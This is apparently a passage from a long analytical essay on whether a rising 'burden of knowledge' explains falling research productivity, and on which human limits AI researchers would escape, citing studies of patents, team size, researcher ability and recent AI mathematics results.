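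Diaconis's experience shows that the Soviet work was an opportunity as well as a burden. Jones's model has separate terms for the two, but a study of team size measures only the response to the burden.

### Are scientists getting narrower?

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) sampled 47,959 articles published between 2010 and 2025 in six broad fields, including computer science. Teams grew by 37% from 2010 to 2022, or about 2.7% a year, slightly faster than Adams and colleagues found for the 1980s and 1990s.

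Their measure of breadth uses the topic labels in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The distance between two topics is one third if they belong to the same subfield, two thirds if they share a field but not a subfield, and 1 if they belong to different fields. An article's breadth is the average distance between two topics drawn at random from it, with prominent topics more likely to be drawn. An article with three equally prominent topics scores 0.22 if all are in one subfield and 0.67 if they come from three different fields.

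On this scale, articles became narrower by 0.014 over 12 years. That is a small change, and computer science articles hardly changed at all. The works that articles cited became slightly more varied, if anything. Researchers seem to have been writing on somewhat narrower subjects while drawing on at least as wide a range of sources.

Nee and colleagues also reconstructed the publication histories of 1,754 randomly chosen authors. After adjusting for field, career length and recent output, they found that authors' records were slightly broader in 2019–2022 than in 2010–2014, by 0.019, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 narrower to 0.046 broader. If breadth had been shrinking by 6% a decade, roughly the rate in Jones's patent data, records would have narrowed by about 0.035, which is well outside the interval.

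This is the strongest evidence against Jones's account of individual researchers, but it has the same flaw as his data on inventors who work in teams. An author's record includes everything she has written with other people, so records could stay just as broad as teams grow, even if each person knows less. But the Soviet study also counted co-authored papers, and it still found that authors' work narrowed. Perhaps knowledge wasn't accumulating fast enough between 2010 and 2022 to produce a similar effect.

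The study also hints at how much narrowing would matter. An increase of one standard deviation in depth, measured by authors' past work in an article's subfield, went with a citation score about 8% higher, compared with only 2% for breadth, where the true figure could easily be zero. If citations are a good guide to the value of ideas, the exponent on breadth in Jones's model, β, may be small. But citations may be a poor guide, since the benefits of breadth could come from a few unusual combinations that an average would hide.

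Changing fields does seem to put researchers at a disadvantage. Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and their co-authors reported in *Nature* in 2025 that research has less impact the further it departs from its author's earlier work. They found that this "pivot penalty" had grown over five decades, as we would expect if each field takes longer to learn. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee of an earlier version praised the data but suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields in the analysis. The lower impact could mean that outsiders do weaker work because they know less, or that insiders are slow to notice outsiders' equally good work.

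### Longer author lists in AI

In his post, Harrison looked for the same trends in AI research. He searched Semantic Scholar, an academic database, and kept 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, covering 1983 to 2023. He chose old venues because their standards had presumably stayed fairly constant. He also collected 1,422 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, keeping only those with more than 15 citations. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and faster on arXiv.

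The choice of venues limits what we can learn from this. Harrison's list includes two of the field's oldest conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, but also a robotics journal and a general computing magazine. It doesn't include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where much of the work on deep learning appeared. His search had returned only 48 papers from NeurIPS, which dates from 1987. The arXiv papers partly fill this gap, but the citation threshold may exaggerate their trend. A paper from 2023 had little time to collect citations, so the recent papers that qualified may come disproportionately from large, well-known groups.

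In a comment, Aaron Scher said he thought changing norms were a more likely explanation. He suggested that graduate students now have to produce more papers, and that one way to do that is to join more of one another's projects. Expectations about how many references a paper should have may also have changed. He added that if ideas were getting harder to find, the number of papers should be growing more slowly than the number of researchers, but he had the impression that it was growing faster.

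Scher makes a good point about norms, but his comparison of papers with researchers has a problem. If students respond to pressure by dividing their work into smaller papers, the number of papers will rise even if ideas are getting harder to find. Neither Scher nor Harrison had the figures available.

Harrison conceded that he had worded his conclusion too strongly, and now described his data as weak evidence that added to a strong prior expectation based on trends in age, specialization and patents. He pointed out that academic norms can't explain why teams of inventors have grown. This is a fair defence of the burden of knowledge in general, but it doesn't show whether AI resembles the other fields. Like running a particle accelerator, training a large model takes expensive hardware and many engineers, who may all appear as authors, so author lists could lengthen even if no individual had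 more to learn.

Harrison thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that the trends would remain if he looked only at researchers' first AI papers. That test would be better because it would remove the effect of a field's members becoming more senior. It still wouldn't separate the burden of knowledge from pressure to publish, which probably affects beginners most. Separating the two would take an AI equivalent of the Soviet collapse, an event that changed how much there was to learn in some parts of the field but not in others.

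### Did deep learning make older knowledge unnecessary?

Another objection to the idea of a rising burden of knowledge is that progress often makes older knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers once spent years mastering the circles upon circles that Ptolemy's system needed to predict the planets' positions. After Copernicus and Kepler, new astronomers no longer had to. Researchers can also use tools they don't understand. A biologist needs to know how to operate an electron microscope, but not how to build one.

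Both points are right, but the long-run trends already include their effects. New technologies replaced old ones throughout the period of Jones's patents, and inventors had better tools every year, yet solo inventors became less likely to change fields. The age of great innovators rose over a century that included the quantum revolution. If these trends do reflect how much people have to learn, replacement and better tools have slowed the burden's growth but not stopped it.

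The Soviet case shows how people respond to additional knowledge, but it is less helpful on how often new knowledge makes old knowledge unnecessary, because the new mathematics mostly added to what Western mathematicians knew. It is more helpful on tools. A mathematician can use a theorem without having studied its proof, much as the biologist uses her microscope, yet teams in the Soviet-rich subfields still grew faster.

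AI may be an exception, because deep learning replaced so much earlier expertise at once. Before 2012, computer vision researchers spent much of their time hand-designing the features a program should look for in an image. Neural networks learn such features from examples, so newcomers could skip much of that craft. The same basic methods then spread to speech and translation, which had each needed their own expertise. Tools have also improved a great deal. Standard software now does the calculus needed to train a network, and anyone can download a trained model and build on it.

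Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) offer a rough way to measure this turnover in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in the text as an idea. An idea becomes established when it appears in at least ten papers two years running, and it dies when it has lost that status for three years. New ideas increased sharply after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, and again after researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Older ideas died off after these breakthroughs, sometimes with a delay.

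Breakthroughs in AI push older knowledge out of use, but they seem to add more than they remove. Each one raised the estimated number of ideas that the field could keep in use. The number actually in use later fell modestly below that ceiling after AlexNet and severely below it after the Transformer. AI also lost fewer ideas than the rest of computer science did. Nouns are a crude measure, because a word may disappear from papers when nobody needs the idea any longer or when the idea has become so basic that nobody mentions it. In the second case, newcomers still have to learn it.

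Lu and colleagues are more worried about concentration. They measured how unevenly papers were spread over keywords, using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, having barely moved before then. They argue that when researchers converge on one successful approach, they lose the variety of ideas that might lead to the next breakthrough. This problem is different from the burden of knowledge, because even a researcher who had read everything would face it. Concentration might even lighten the burden for a while, since someone who learns the dominant approach can follow more of the field.

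Lu and colleagues' career data suggest that AI has not been very hard to enter. They recorded 918,862 moves by authors between AI, systems and theory, 54% of them into AI. This share is less striking because AI was already a large part of computer science, but more people moved into AI than out of it every year. After adjusting for publication record and time spent in the current field, they found that researchers were most likely to move at an "age" of 31.8. They describe these people as mid-career, but their supplement counts age from a researcher's first publication, which would put the peak more than three decades into a publishing career.

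Few people would be likely to take up AI so late if it required many years of new training. But the study's AI category includes medical image analysis and even QR codes, so a researcher could move into it by applying standard methods to a familiar problem. Such moves would be evidence that tools have reduced how much people must learn to use AI methods. An automated AI researcher would have to improve the methods, and these moves wouldn't show how much someone must learn to do that.

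One of their findings does fit a rising burden. In 73,089 peer reviews, mostly from AI conferences, reviewers' average confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Reviewers may be less confident because each knows a smaller part of the field. Lu and colleagues also mention an influx of inexperienced reviewers and the difficulty of matching papers to experts. The mix of conferences changed too, since every review from before 2021 comes from ICLR and most of the other conferences enter the data only in 2023 or later.

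The temporary fall in physicists' ages during the quantum revolution suggests a better test. If deep learning reduced the burden in AI, the researchers behind its main advances should have started younger than the previous generation, and their successors should now be starting later. Harrison did not collect ages, because he would have had to look up each author's date of birth by hand, and Lu and colleagues measured only the time since first publication. AlexNet alone could support either view. Two of its three authors were graduate students, but the third, Geoffrey Hinton, was in his sixties and had worked on neural networks for decades.

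## How much of the fall in research productivity does it explain?

Inventors and mathematicians probably have more to learn than their predecessors did, but that could be only a small part of why research has become less productive. To judge how much the burden of knowledge matters, we need to know how far productivity has fallen and what else might have lowered it.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

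The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divides a rate of progress by the number of researchers who produced it. Chip companies have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), which is growth of roughly 35% a year. But by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Since the rate of progress hadn't changed, research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its old level.

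The 2017 working paper reports that research productivity in chips fell by an average of 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for medical advances against cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the individual companies that Bloom and colleagues studied, by around 10% a year on average, though these data were of lower quality.

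Perhaps every line of research eventually stops producing results, and progress continues because people keep opening new ones. Case studies of old lines would then overstate the overall fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the whole US economy. They measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired.

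By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Between the 1960s and the 2000s alone, productivity fell by a factor of eight. Science may show a similar pattern, as Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reviews evidence that discoveries are getting smaller on average.

One objection is that these figures measure progress in percentages. The OECD illustrates the dispute with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, so in one sense ideas were no harder to find. But 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of a yield of 100 bushels and only 1% of a yield of 150. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, therefore fell by a third.

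"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges that its definition of research productivity is a convenience and that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Percentages are the right measure for a software-driven takeoff, where the question is how quickly each doubling follows the last. But when productivity is measured this way, some of the fall needs no special explanation. In Benjamin Jones's model, the corn example is a field where χ is zero and breadth is constant. The growth rate still declines, even though new ideas have not become harder to find and researchers' expertise has not narrowed.

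### What else could have lowered productivity?

Bloom and colleagues measured the fall in research productivity but did not identify its cause. They describe Benjamin Jones's work on the burden of knowledge as complementary to theirs. They also suggest that research productivity in chips may have dropped so fast because companies expanded their research so much, which would use up the easy ideas sooner.

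Duplication probably contributed too, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of the fall. If the number of researchers had grown 23-fold within a fixed set of specialties, and duplication were as strong as in the worked example above (σ = 0.2), each researcher's output would have fallen by nearly half. Research productivity actually fell by a factor of 41.

Jones's model also leaves out some plausible causes. As research expands, it may draw in less capable researchers. The institutions that fund and judge research may also have deteriorated. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* raises this possibility, suggesting that people may have become worse at making discoveries even though their tools have improved. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If good inventions spread slowly through the economy,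 TFP will grow slowly however inventive researchers are. This might explain some of the national figures, but it is less convincing for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself.

### Are researchers less able than they used to be?

The share of the American workforce employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If most researchers then were unusually good at research, employers must since have hired less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate how much average ability has fallen as a result.

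Nobody has tested researchers' ability consistently over sixty years, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. In their model, people differ in how much they would gain from college and in their talent for research and for other graduate jobs. They decide whether to go to college, and graduates then decide whether to become researchers.

Two patterns suggest that the newcomers were weaker. Earnings have become more unequal among researchers and among other graduates since 1960, as we would expect if less able people had joined both groups. People who leave research also tend to earn less than the researchers who stay, while people who enter it from other graduate jobs earn more than the colleagues they leave. The people closest to switching between research and other graduate jobs therefore seem to be below-average researchers but above average in other jobs.

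Ekerdt and Wu estimated in 2024 that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In an appendix they updated in July 2026, the figure is 52.6% for 1960–2021. In their analysis of immigrants, which starts in 1970, the baseline fall is 37.6%. It shrinks to 31.7% if every gap between immigrants and other workers reflects a difference in ability, but Ekerdt and Wu consider the differences this implies implausibly large. Nearly all of the decline in ability comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has fallen.

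An eightfold fall in research productivity is three halvings. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, lower average ability accounts for about one of them, and other causes account for the remaining fourfold fall. This division is rough because the periods don't match exactly.

Their estimate depends heavily on why earnings became more unequal. Employers may now pay more for the same differences in talent, in which case a change in pay would appear in the model as a change in people. The model also assumes that the spread of talent in the population has stayed the same since 1960. However, some evidence from outside the model supports the direction of their estimate. In two long-running surveys of Americans, scientists and engineers in the younger generation had lower test scores than those in the older one, while other workers' scores showed no such shift.

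The patent evidence is more ambiguous. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjustment for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu compared only the first ten years of each career, and they note that the burden of knowledge could still explain some of the gap. An inventor with few citations early in a career may be less able or may just have more left to learn.

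Ekerdt and Wu call the loss of ability transitional because it stops growing once the research share of the workforce stops rising. Economists who treat the whole productivity decline as permanent are therefore too pessimistic about growth. In the 2024 paper, correcting for ability raised predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85. But the part of the decline that Ekerdt and Wu treat as permanent still combines fishing out with the burden of knowledge, the cause that matters most here.

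### The case against the premise

In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find and anyone who tells you otherwise* (2022), the psychologist Adam Mastroianni thinks the search for a cause starts from a mistake. He recounts that in the 1890s the physicist Albert Michelson expected future discoveries to lie "in the sixth place of decimals". Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. He argues that every generation is tempted to believe it arrived just as the easy ideas ran out, because past ideas look obvious once someone has explained them, while future ideas always look obscure.

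Mastroianni also argues that each discovery makes others possible. This is probably true, but it doesn't contradict Bloom and colleagues. In Jones's model, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive whenever χ is positive. But for a fixed number of researchers to sustain steady percentage growth, χ must be at least 1, and higher still if expertise is narrowing.

He objects more directly to the burden of knowledge. If students had to work through all the earlier discoveries first, he writes, we would find them lamenting "I'm only up to Huygens!" In fact, PhD students do original research from their first day. He is right that nobody learns a science in historical order. But we would also expect specialists to start research early, since a student can contribute quickly to a supervisor's project if she has to master only a small part of the field. The difficulty comes later, when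 she has an idea that requires knowledge from outside that part.

Perhaps Mastroianni's most interesting evidence is his own notebooks, which record 59 ideas he pitched to his adviser during the first two years of his PhD. Two became research projects. Only 26% of the rejected ideas were dropped because someone had already done them, while most just weren't very interesting. His published work includes a study of whether conversations end when people want them to, which he says someone could have run a century ago. At least in his area of psychology, the difficulty was choosing a good idea rather than finding a new one. But psychology is a young science, as he acknowledges, and one student's notes are weak evidence about chip design.

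He also considers it unsurprising, and fairly harmless, that output per person falls when more people join a task. Crowding can explain that fall, but it has more trouble explaining why researchers' total output didn't rise. With 23 times the research effort of the 1930s, TFP should have grown at least somewhat faster, even if most of the added researchers got in one another's way. Instead it grew more slowly, which is why research productivity fell by a factor of 41 rather than 23. Something must have become harder or worse, even if it was only sustaining percentage growth from a higher starting point.

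Mastroianni himself suspects that professional science is to blame. He argues that competition for academic jobs selects careerists and that peer review lets established researchers block work that threatens their theories. Both complaints are plausible for universities. But chip and seed companies don't need a journal's approval to use an idea, and research productivity in those industries fell about as fast as in the economy as a whole. This makes institutional decay less likely to be the main cause, but doesn't rule it out, because bad academic institutions might still harm industry by supplying it with fewer fundamental discoveries.

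### What is left for the burden?

Larger teams explain only part of the 50% fall in patents per American R&D worker that Jones attributed to them. If people are named on patents as often as before, the overall growth in average team size from 1.70 to 2.25 people lowers patents per inventor by about 24% (1 − 1.70/2.25), and the steeper American trend lowers them by about 32%. The average team would have had to double to 3.4 people to halve patents per inventor.

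Something else must therefore have reduced patents per worker by a further quarter to a third. Jones suggested that basic research may have grown faster than other research. Many basic scientists never patent anything, so hiring more of them lowers the ratio even if nobody has become less productive.

Research productivity in the US economy fell by a factor of 1.7, or about 41%, from the 1980s to the 2000s, the period that best matches Jones's patents. With β at 0.5, a rough estimate is that the narrowing in Jones's patent data would have lowered output by about 6% over those two decades. Under the much more generous assumptions that the burden caused all the growth in American team size and that larger teams produce no better patents, the loss is about 27%.

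So the burden might explain anything from a small fraction of the fall to more than half. The upper figure seems too high, because teams also grew for other reasons and having several specialists presumably improves some patents. The lower figure depends on a guess about β and a crude measure of breadth.

The burden of knowledge is a less promising explanation for the fall in earlier decades. If productivity fell eightfold from the 1960s to the 2000s but only 1.7-fold after the 1980s, it must have fallen nearly fivefold between the 1960s and the 1980s. Knowledge accumulates gradually, so it is hard to see why people would suddenly have had so much more to learn in the 1970s and then have adapted so much better afterwards.

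Bloom and colleagues' measure may also miss some of the burden's effect. Most students don't count as researchers until someone pays them to do research. If training takes longer, the same population supplies fewer working researchers, but each may produce as much per year as before. That would slow progress without lowering measured research productivity.

Better productivity data wouldn't show how much of the fall the burden of knowledge explains because, as Jones warned, such data can't separate the burden from fishing out, the depletion of easy ideas. For instance, the time between an inventor's patents grew longer in 11 of the 36 technology fields Jones studied, and drugs, biotechnology and organic compounds influenced the overall trend most. That looks like a shortage of easy ideas in pharmaceuticals, but inventors who knew less of their field would also have ideas less often.

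Jones's evidence from careers has the opposite limitation. Later starts and larger teams are signs of a burden, but they don't show whether easy ideas were also running out. To divide the decline between the two causes, we would need to measure the second separately, which Jones left as a challenge for future research.

### Which causes would AI researchers inherit?

For AI, the size of each cause matters less than whether it depends on researchers being human. Hiring more human researchers may mean accepting weaker candidates, while a developer can run more copies of its best system. If Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is roughly right, avoiding that decline in quality could help more than avoiding narrow expertise. But copies of one system are likely to have the same ideas, so duplication could get worse.

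The answers in the table follow from how each cause works, not from measurements of AI researchers.

| Cause of the fall | Would AI researchers inherit it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Mostly not in its human form | It comes from slow learning, limited memory and short careers, though AI systems may still have to acquire tacit knowledge |
| Fishing out | Yes | The easy ideas are gone, whoever is looking |
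| Duplication | Yes, and perhaps more of it | Copies of one system may try the same things unless someone gives them different tasks |
| Lower average ability | No, if there is enough computing power | Every copy is as able as the original, but a shortage of chips could force developers to use weaker systems |
| Institutional decay | Partly | AI systems don't need tenure, but cautious or badly informed people may still decide which projects get computing power |
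| Ideas becoming harder to sell | Hardly, within AI research | A company can use a better training method in its own next system without finding a buyer |
| Measuring progress in percentages | Yes | Each doubling of efficiency is a larger absolute gain than the one before |

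## Which human limits on learning do AI researchers lack?

In Jones's account, the burden of knowledge exists because people learn slowly, can remember only so much, have short careers and can't hand over what they know. Language models, the AI systems most likely to automate AI research, differ from people in all four ways. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, but the differences are less complete than one might assume from hearing that they have "read everything".

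### Twenty-five years of reading

Suppose a field has produced 100,000 papers of 7,500 words each. This is a fairly small field, as computer science has produced millions of papers. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need 50,000 hours to read all 100,000, or 25 years at 2,000 hours a year. She would be about 50 when she finished, without having done any research.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of a word each. During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The 100,000 papers come to about 1 billion tokens. They would make up 0.005% of a training run of 20 trillion tokens, or about seven minutes if the run lasted 100 days.

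Training is this fast because thousands of chips process different pieces of text at once, and the updates from all of them go into one set of weights. People can also read in parallel, but if ten people each read a different paper, each person learns the contents of only one.

This advantage would remain even if the literature grew much larger. If the number of papers doubled every decade for a century, it would grow about a thousandfold. A person would then need more than 25,000 working years to read them all, but the papers would still make up only about 5% of the same training run.

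This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because nobody becomes a researcher by reading a whole literature. A student can read 500 well-chosen papers in 250 hours, about six weeks of full-time work, yet a PhD takes years. Most of that time goes into understanding the material and practising with it. Reading speed therefore matters more for breadth of knowledge than for reaching the research frontier in one specialty.

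Models also learn much less than people do from each page. A person would need half a million working years to read all 20 trillion tokens, and human experts learn their fields from a tiny fraction of that. A model trained on each of the 100,000 papers only once would probably retain little of the detail in many of them. Developers can make up for this by repeating the papers, and ten passes would take 70 minutes of the run instead of seven.

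### Memory, careers and copies

A model's memory is also limited, because a fixed number of weights can store only so much. But developers can raise that limit, unlike a student's, by paying more to train and run a larger model.

A model can also look things up through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in stored text and places them in the model's context. A context of a million tokens holds about 100 of our papers. A thousand copies of the model could together hold all 100,000 papers in context at once, but each copy would see only its own 100, and the copies would have to pool what they found.

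People also have libraries and search engines, but a specialist rarely searches for an idea she has never heard of. A model trained on every field retains a rough outline of each, so it is more likely to search for the right things. Its weights provide broad coverage, and retrieval adds details that it did not retain or that appeared after its training ended.

The third limit is the length of a career. A model doesn't age, but developers often replace it within a year or so, and a new model with new weights usually has to learn from the training text from scratch. Successive AI models therefore relearn existing knowledge much more often than successive generations of people do.

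They can afford to because copies share the cost. A developer can train one model and copy its weights to any number of machines, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and supports a million copies. Training then costs $1,000 per copy, and our field's 0.005% share of that is five cents. A person paid $100,000 a year would earn $2.5 million during her 25 years of reading, and the next person would need the same time and pay.

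This changes the trade-off in Jones's model between the cost of extra breadth and what it earns. A developer pays for extra breadth once and benefits from it in every copy, so it would rarely make sense to stop before the AI had learned the whole field. Jones set aside this case, in which everybody learns everything.

The gain in output from mastering a whole field depends on β, the exponent on breadth in Jones's formula. A researcher who has mastered all of a field has 20 times the breadth of an otherwise identical specialist who has mastered 5% of it, so her output is 20^β times as high. She produces about 4.5 times as much if β is 0.5, but only about 1.35 times as much if β is 0.1. As long as she keeps up with the field, her breadth also can't shrink relative to it, so the burden of knowledge would no longer slow the growth of her output.

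These figures assume that she knows every part of the field up to its frontier. A model might instead know a little about everything, like a well-read science journalist, in which case the formula would greatly overstate its advantage.

### Seeing combinations that specialists miss

The main argument for breadth is that many new ideas combine old ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl took this view of innovation from the economist Martin Weitzman and applied it to AI.

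A researcher who knows a tenth of the ideas in her field knows both ideas in only 1% of the possible pairs. Ten specialists who have each mastered a different tenth know every idea between them, but only 10% of pairs, and 1% of combinations of three, fall within any one specialist's knowledge. They could find the remaining combinations by talking to one another, but they would have to know what to ask about. A researcher who knew every idea would have every combination available to her.

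Most combinations of ideas are worthless, and a field with 10,000 ideas has about 50 million pairs. According to Mi and colleagues, later models by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide innovation into predicting which combinations will work and testing them. Suppose one pair in a million is useful. A researcher who picked pairs at random would need about a million tests for each success. If AI could narrow the candidates until one in a thousand was useful, each success would take about a thousand tests. Someone would still have to run those tests, which might take seconds each on a computer or months each in a laboratory.

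Jones suggested in 2025 that AI's breadth might be an essential advantage, citing GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposes new materials, and software that plans how to synthesize a chemical. He points out that such systems can identify combinations of molecules or reaction steps that people would find hard or costly to see. Both are good examples of searching many combinations, but each works within one specialty, so they are weaker evidence that knowing many fields helps. His suggestion also comes from his review of other people's research. His own model treats creative search as one research task among others and doesn't estimate the value of breadth.

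### When condensing knowledge backfires

In Mi and colleagues' model, AI turns the stock of knowledge, *N*, into a smaller amount of refined knowledge, *x*, and the more advanced the AI, *A*, the more it condenses:

x = N / A

People then combine the refined knowledge into new technologies. Having more of it helps them at first, because they have more ideas to work with, but beyond some point there is more than they can handle. If we call the ideal amount *x̂*, their formula for research productivity can be rearranged as

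f(x) = f(x̂) · exp(−k [ln(x/x̂)]²)

where *k* sets how quickly productivity falls as people move away from the ideal. Let *k* be 1 and the ideal be 100 units. Researchers who have to cope with 200 units are then 38% less productive than they could be. AI that condenses the 200 units to 100 removes the whole loss. If it goes on condensing to 50, productivity is again 38% below its peak, this time because the AI has filtered out ideas that people could have used.

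This example holds the stock of knowledge fixed. In the full model, new technologies add to the stock while AI keeps improving, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two. In what Mi and colleagues call the "AI trap", people already have somewhat less refined knowledge than is ideal, and faster AI progress leaves them with even less.

The trap lowers each researcher's output but not long-run growth. In this model, the economy's growth rate equals the rate of AI progress divided by a constant, so faster AI progress always raises growth eventually. An economy in the trap needs a larger share of its workforce in research to grow at that rate.

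The model applies to human researchers who use AI, because it assumes that only people can recombine ideas. If an automated AI researcher could also recombine ideas, productivity would no longer depend on how much refined knowledge a human brain can handle. Filtering might still lose information, because an AI agent that worked from summaries could miss a detail that seemed unimportant to the person or AI that wrote them. But the agent could go back to the original papers much more easily than a person could.

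### Six months in mathematics

The assumption that AI can't produce new ideas looked more reasonable in January 2026, when Mi and colleagues released their paper, than it does now. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI systems solved some of the 32 alone, and people solved others with a great deal of AI help. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

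These results spanned many areas of mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), released in August, ranged from high-dimensional geometry and coding theory to group theory and operator algebras. On October 6 the company released 722 more papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that these papers covered most broad areas of mathematics, fully solved 63% of the problems, and solved special cases of another 27%.

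*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the October release, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, so roughly four fifths of the 372 came from other areas. The release included major problems in these fields as well as neglected ones at their edges. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the group theorist Xiaolei Wu describes opening the group theory section and finding almost all the major open problems in the field.

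One internal model produced all of these results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service.

This is strong evidence that the model escaped the human trade-off between breadth and depth. A mathematician usually needs years of training to reach the frontier of one subfield, but the model reached the frontier of dozens. It also supports the first premise of Harrison's argument, that a system can learn a field well enough from its publications to add to it. At least in mathematics, AI has evidently learned each subject in more depth than a journalist would.

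It is less clear how often the model succeeded in each subfield, because we don't have a breakdown of its failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. The model could have been much stronger in some areas than in others and still have produced a list that covered most of mathematics.

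### Did the proofs join distant fields?

If the recombination argument is right, results should be spread widely, and individual proofs should combine ideas that specialists would have kept apart.

A model that has learned everyone's papers can draw on many more techniques than a single mathematician. The best example comes from Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who responded to the October release. He recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. His favourite replaces a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature, which Hannah Alpert extended in a second paper. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart".

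Other results are more ambiguous. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. That is certainly recombination, but some number theorists presumably knew both methods. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof combines number theory with the theory of computation, but people working on this problem had been combining them for decades.

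These examples attracted attention because they were striking, so we can't tell how typical they are. The reference lists of the 722 papers would be better evidence. Applying Nee and colleagues' measure of the distance between topics to those lists could show whether the AI papers draw on more distant subjects than human papers about similar problems do.

We can largely dismiss the suspicion that AI succeeded by trying huge numbers of cases until it hit on a counterexample. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share among AI solutions to the top 300 problems and a slightly higher share, about a quarter, among human solutions from the past decade.

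The results also bear on fishing out, because there was evidently a lot left for a better researcher to prove. The system solved several hundred problems with a few hours of computing each, including many that people had tried and failed to solve. If mathematicians had nearly exhausted what anyone could prove, even a system that learned faster would have found little.

But the model may have succeeded because it knew more subfields, or because it was more skilful within each one. Effort could also explain some of the difference, because a mathematician can spend years on only a handful of problems, while OpenAI could try 4,000. The burden of knowledge clearly didn't stop the AI, but we can't tell from these results how much it had been holding back the mathematicians.

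Some problems may have stayed listed as open because their solutions had been forgotten. A website that lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed the status of 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of the solutions were already years old. Those cases are very clear examples of the burden of knowledge, since the people who cared about the questions hadn't read the answers already in the literature.

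### Are human teams getting smaller?

If AI can supply knowledge that a researcher lacks, human teams should shrink, as Jones expects. The first evidence points in that direction, but the differences are small.

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 144,930 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in journals from PLoS, a non-profit publisher, and the Nature Portfolio. They used each paper's wording to estimate how much of its text a language model had substantially altered. They counted a paper as having strong signs of AI if it scored higher than 95% of the papers the same publisher released before ChatGPT. They then paired each of these papers with a recent, lower-scoring one from the same journal and discipline whose first and last authors had similar publication records.

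| Journals | Signs of AI-assisted writing | Authors per paper | Average years since authors' first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLoS | Strong | 5.81 | 17.2 |
| PLoS | Weak or none | 6.07 | 17.8 |
| Nature Portfolio | Strong | 8.50 | 20.9 |
| Nature Portfolio | Weak or none | 8.76 | 21.5 |

Teams with strong signs of AI use were about 4% smaller in the PLoS journals and 3% smaller in the Nature ones, though the second difference could be due to chance. Their members had also been publishing for about seven months less. If scientific teams grow at the rate Nee and colleagues found, a 4% reduction would undo about a year and a half of growth.

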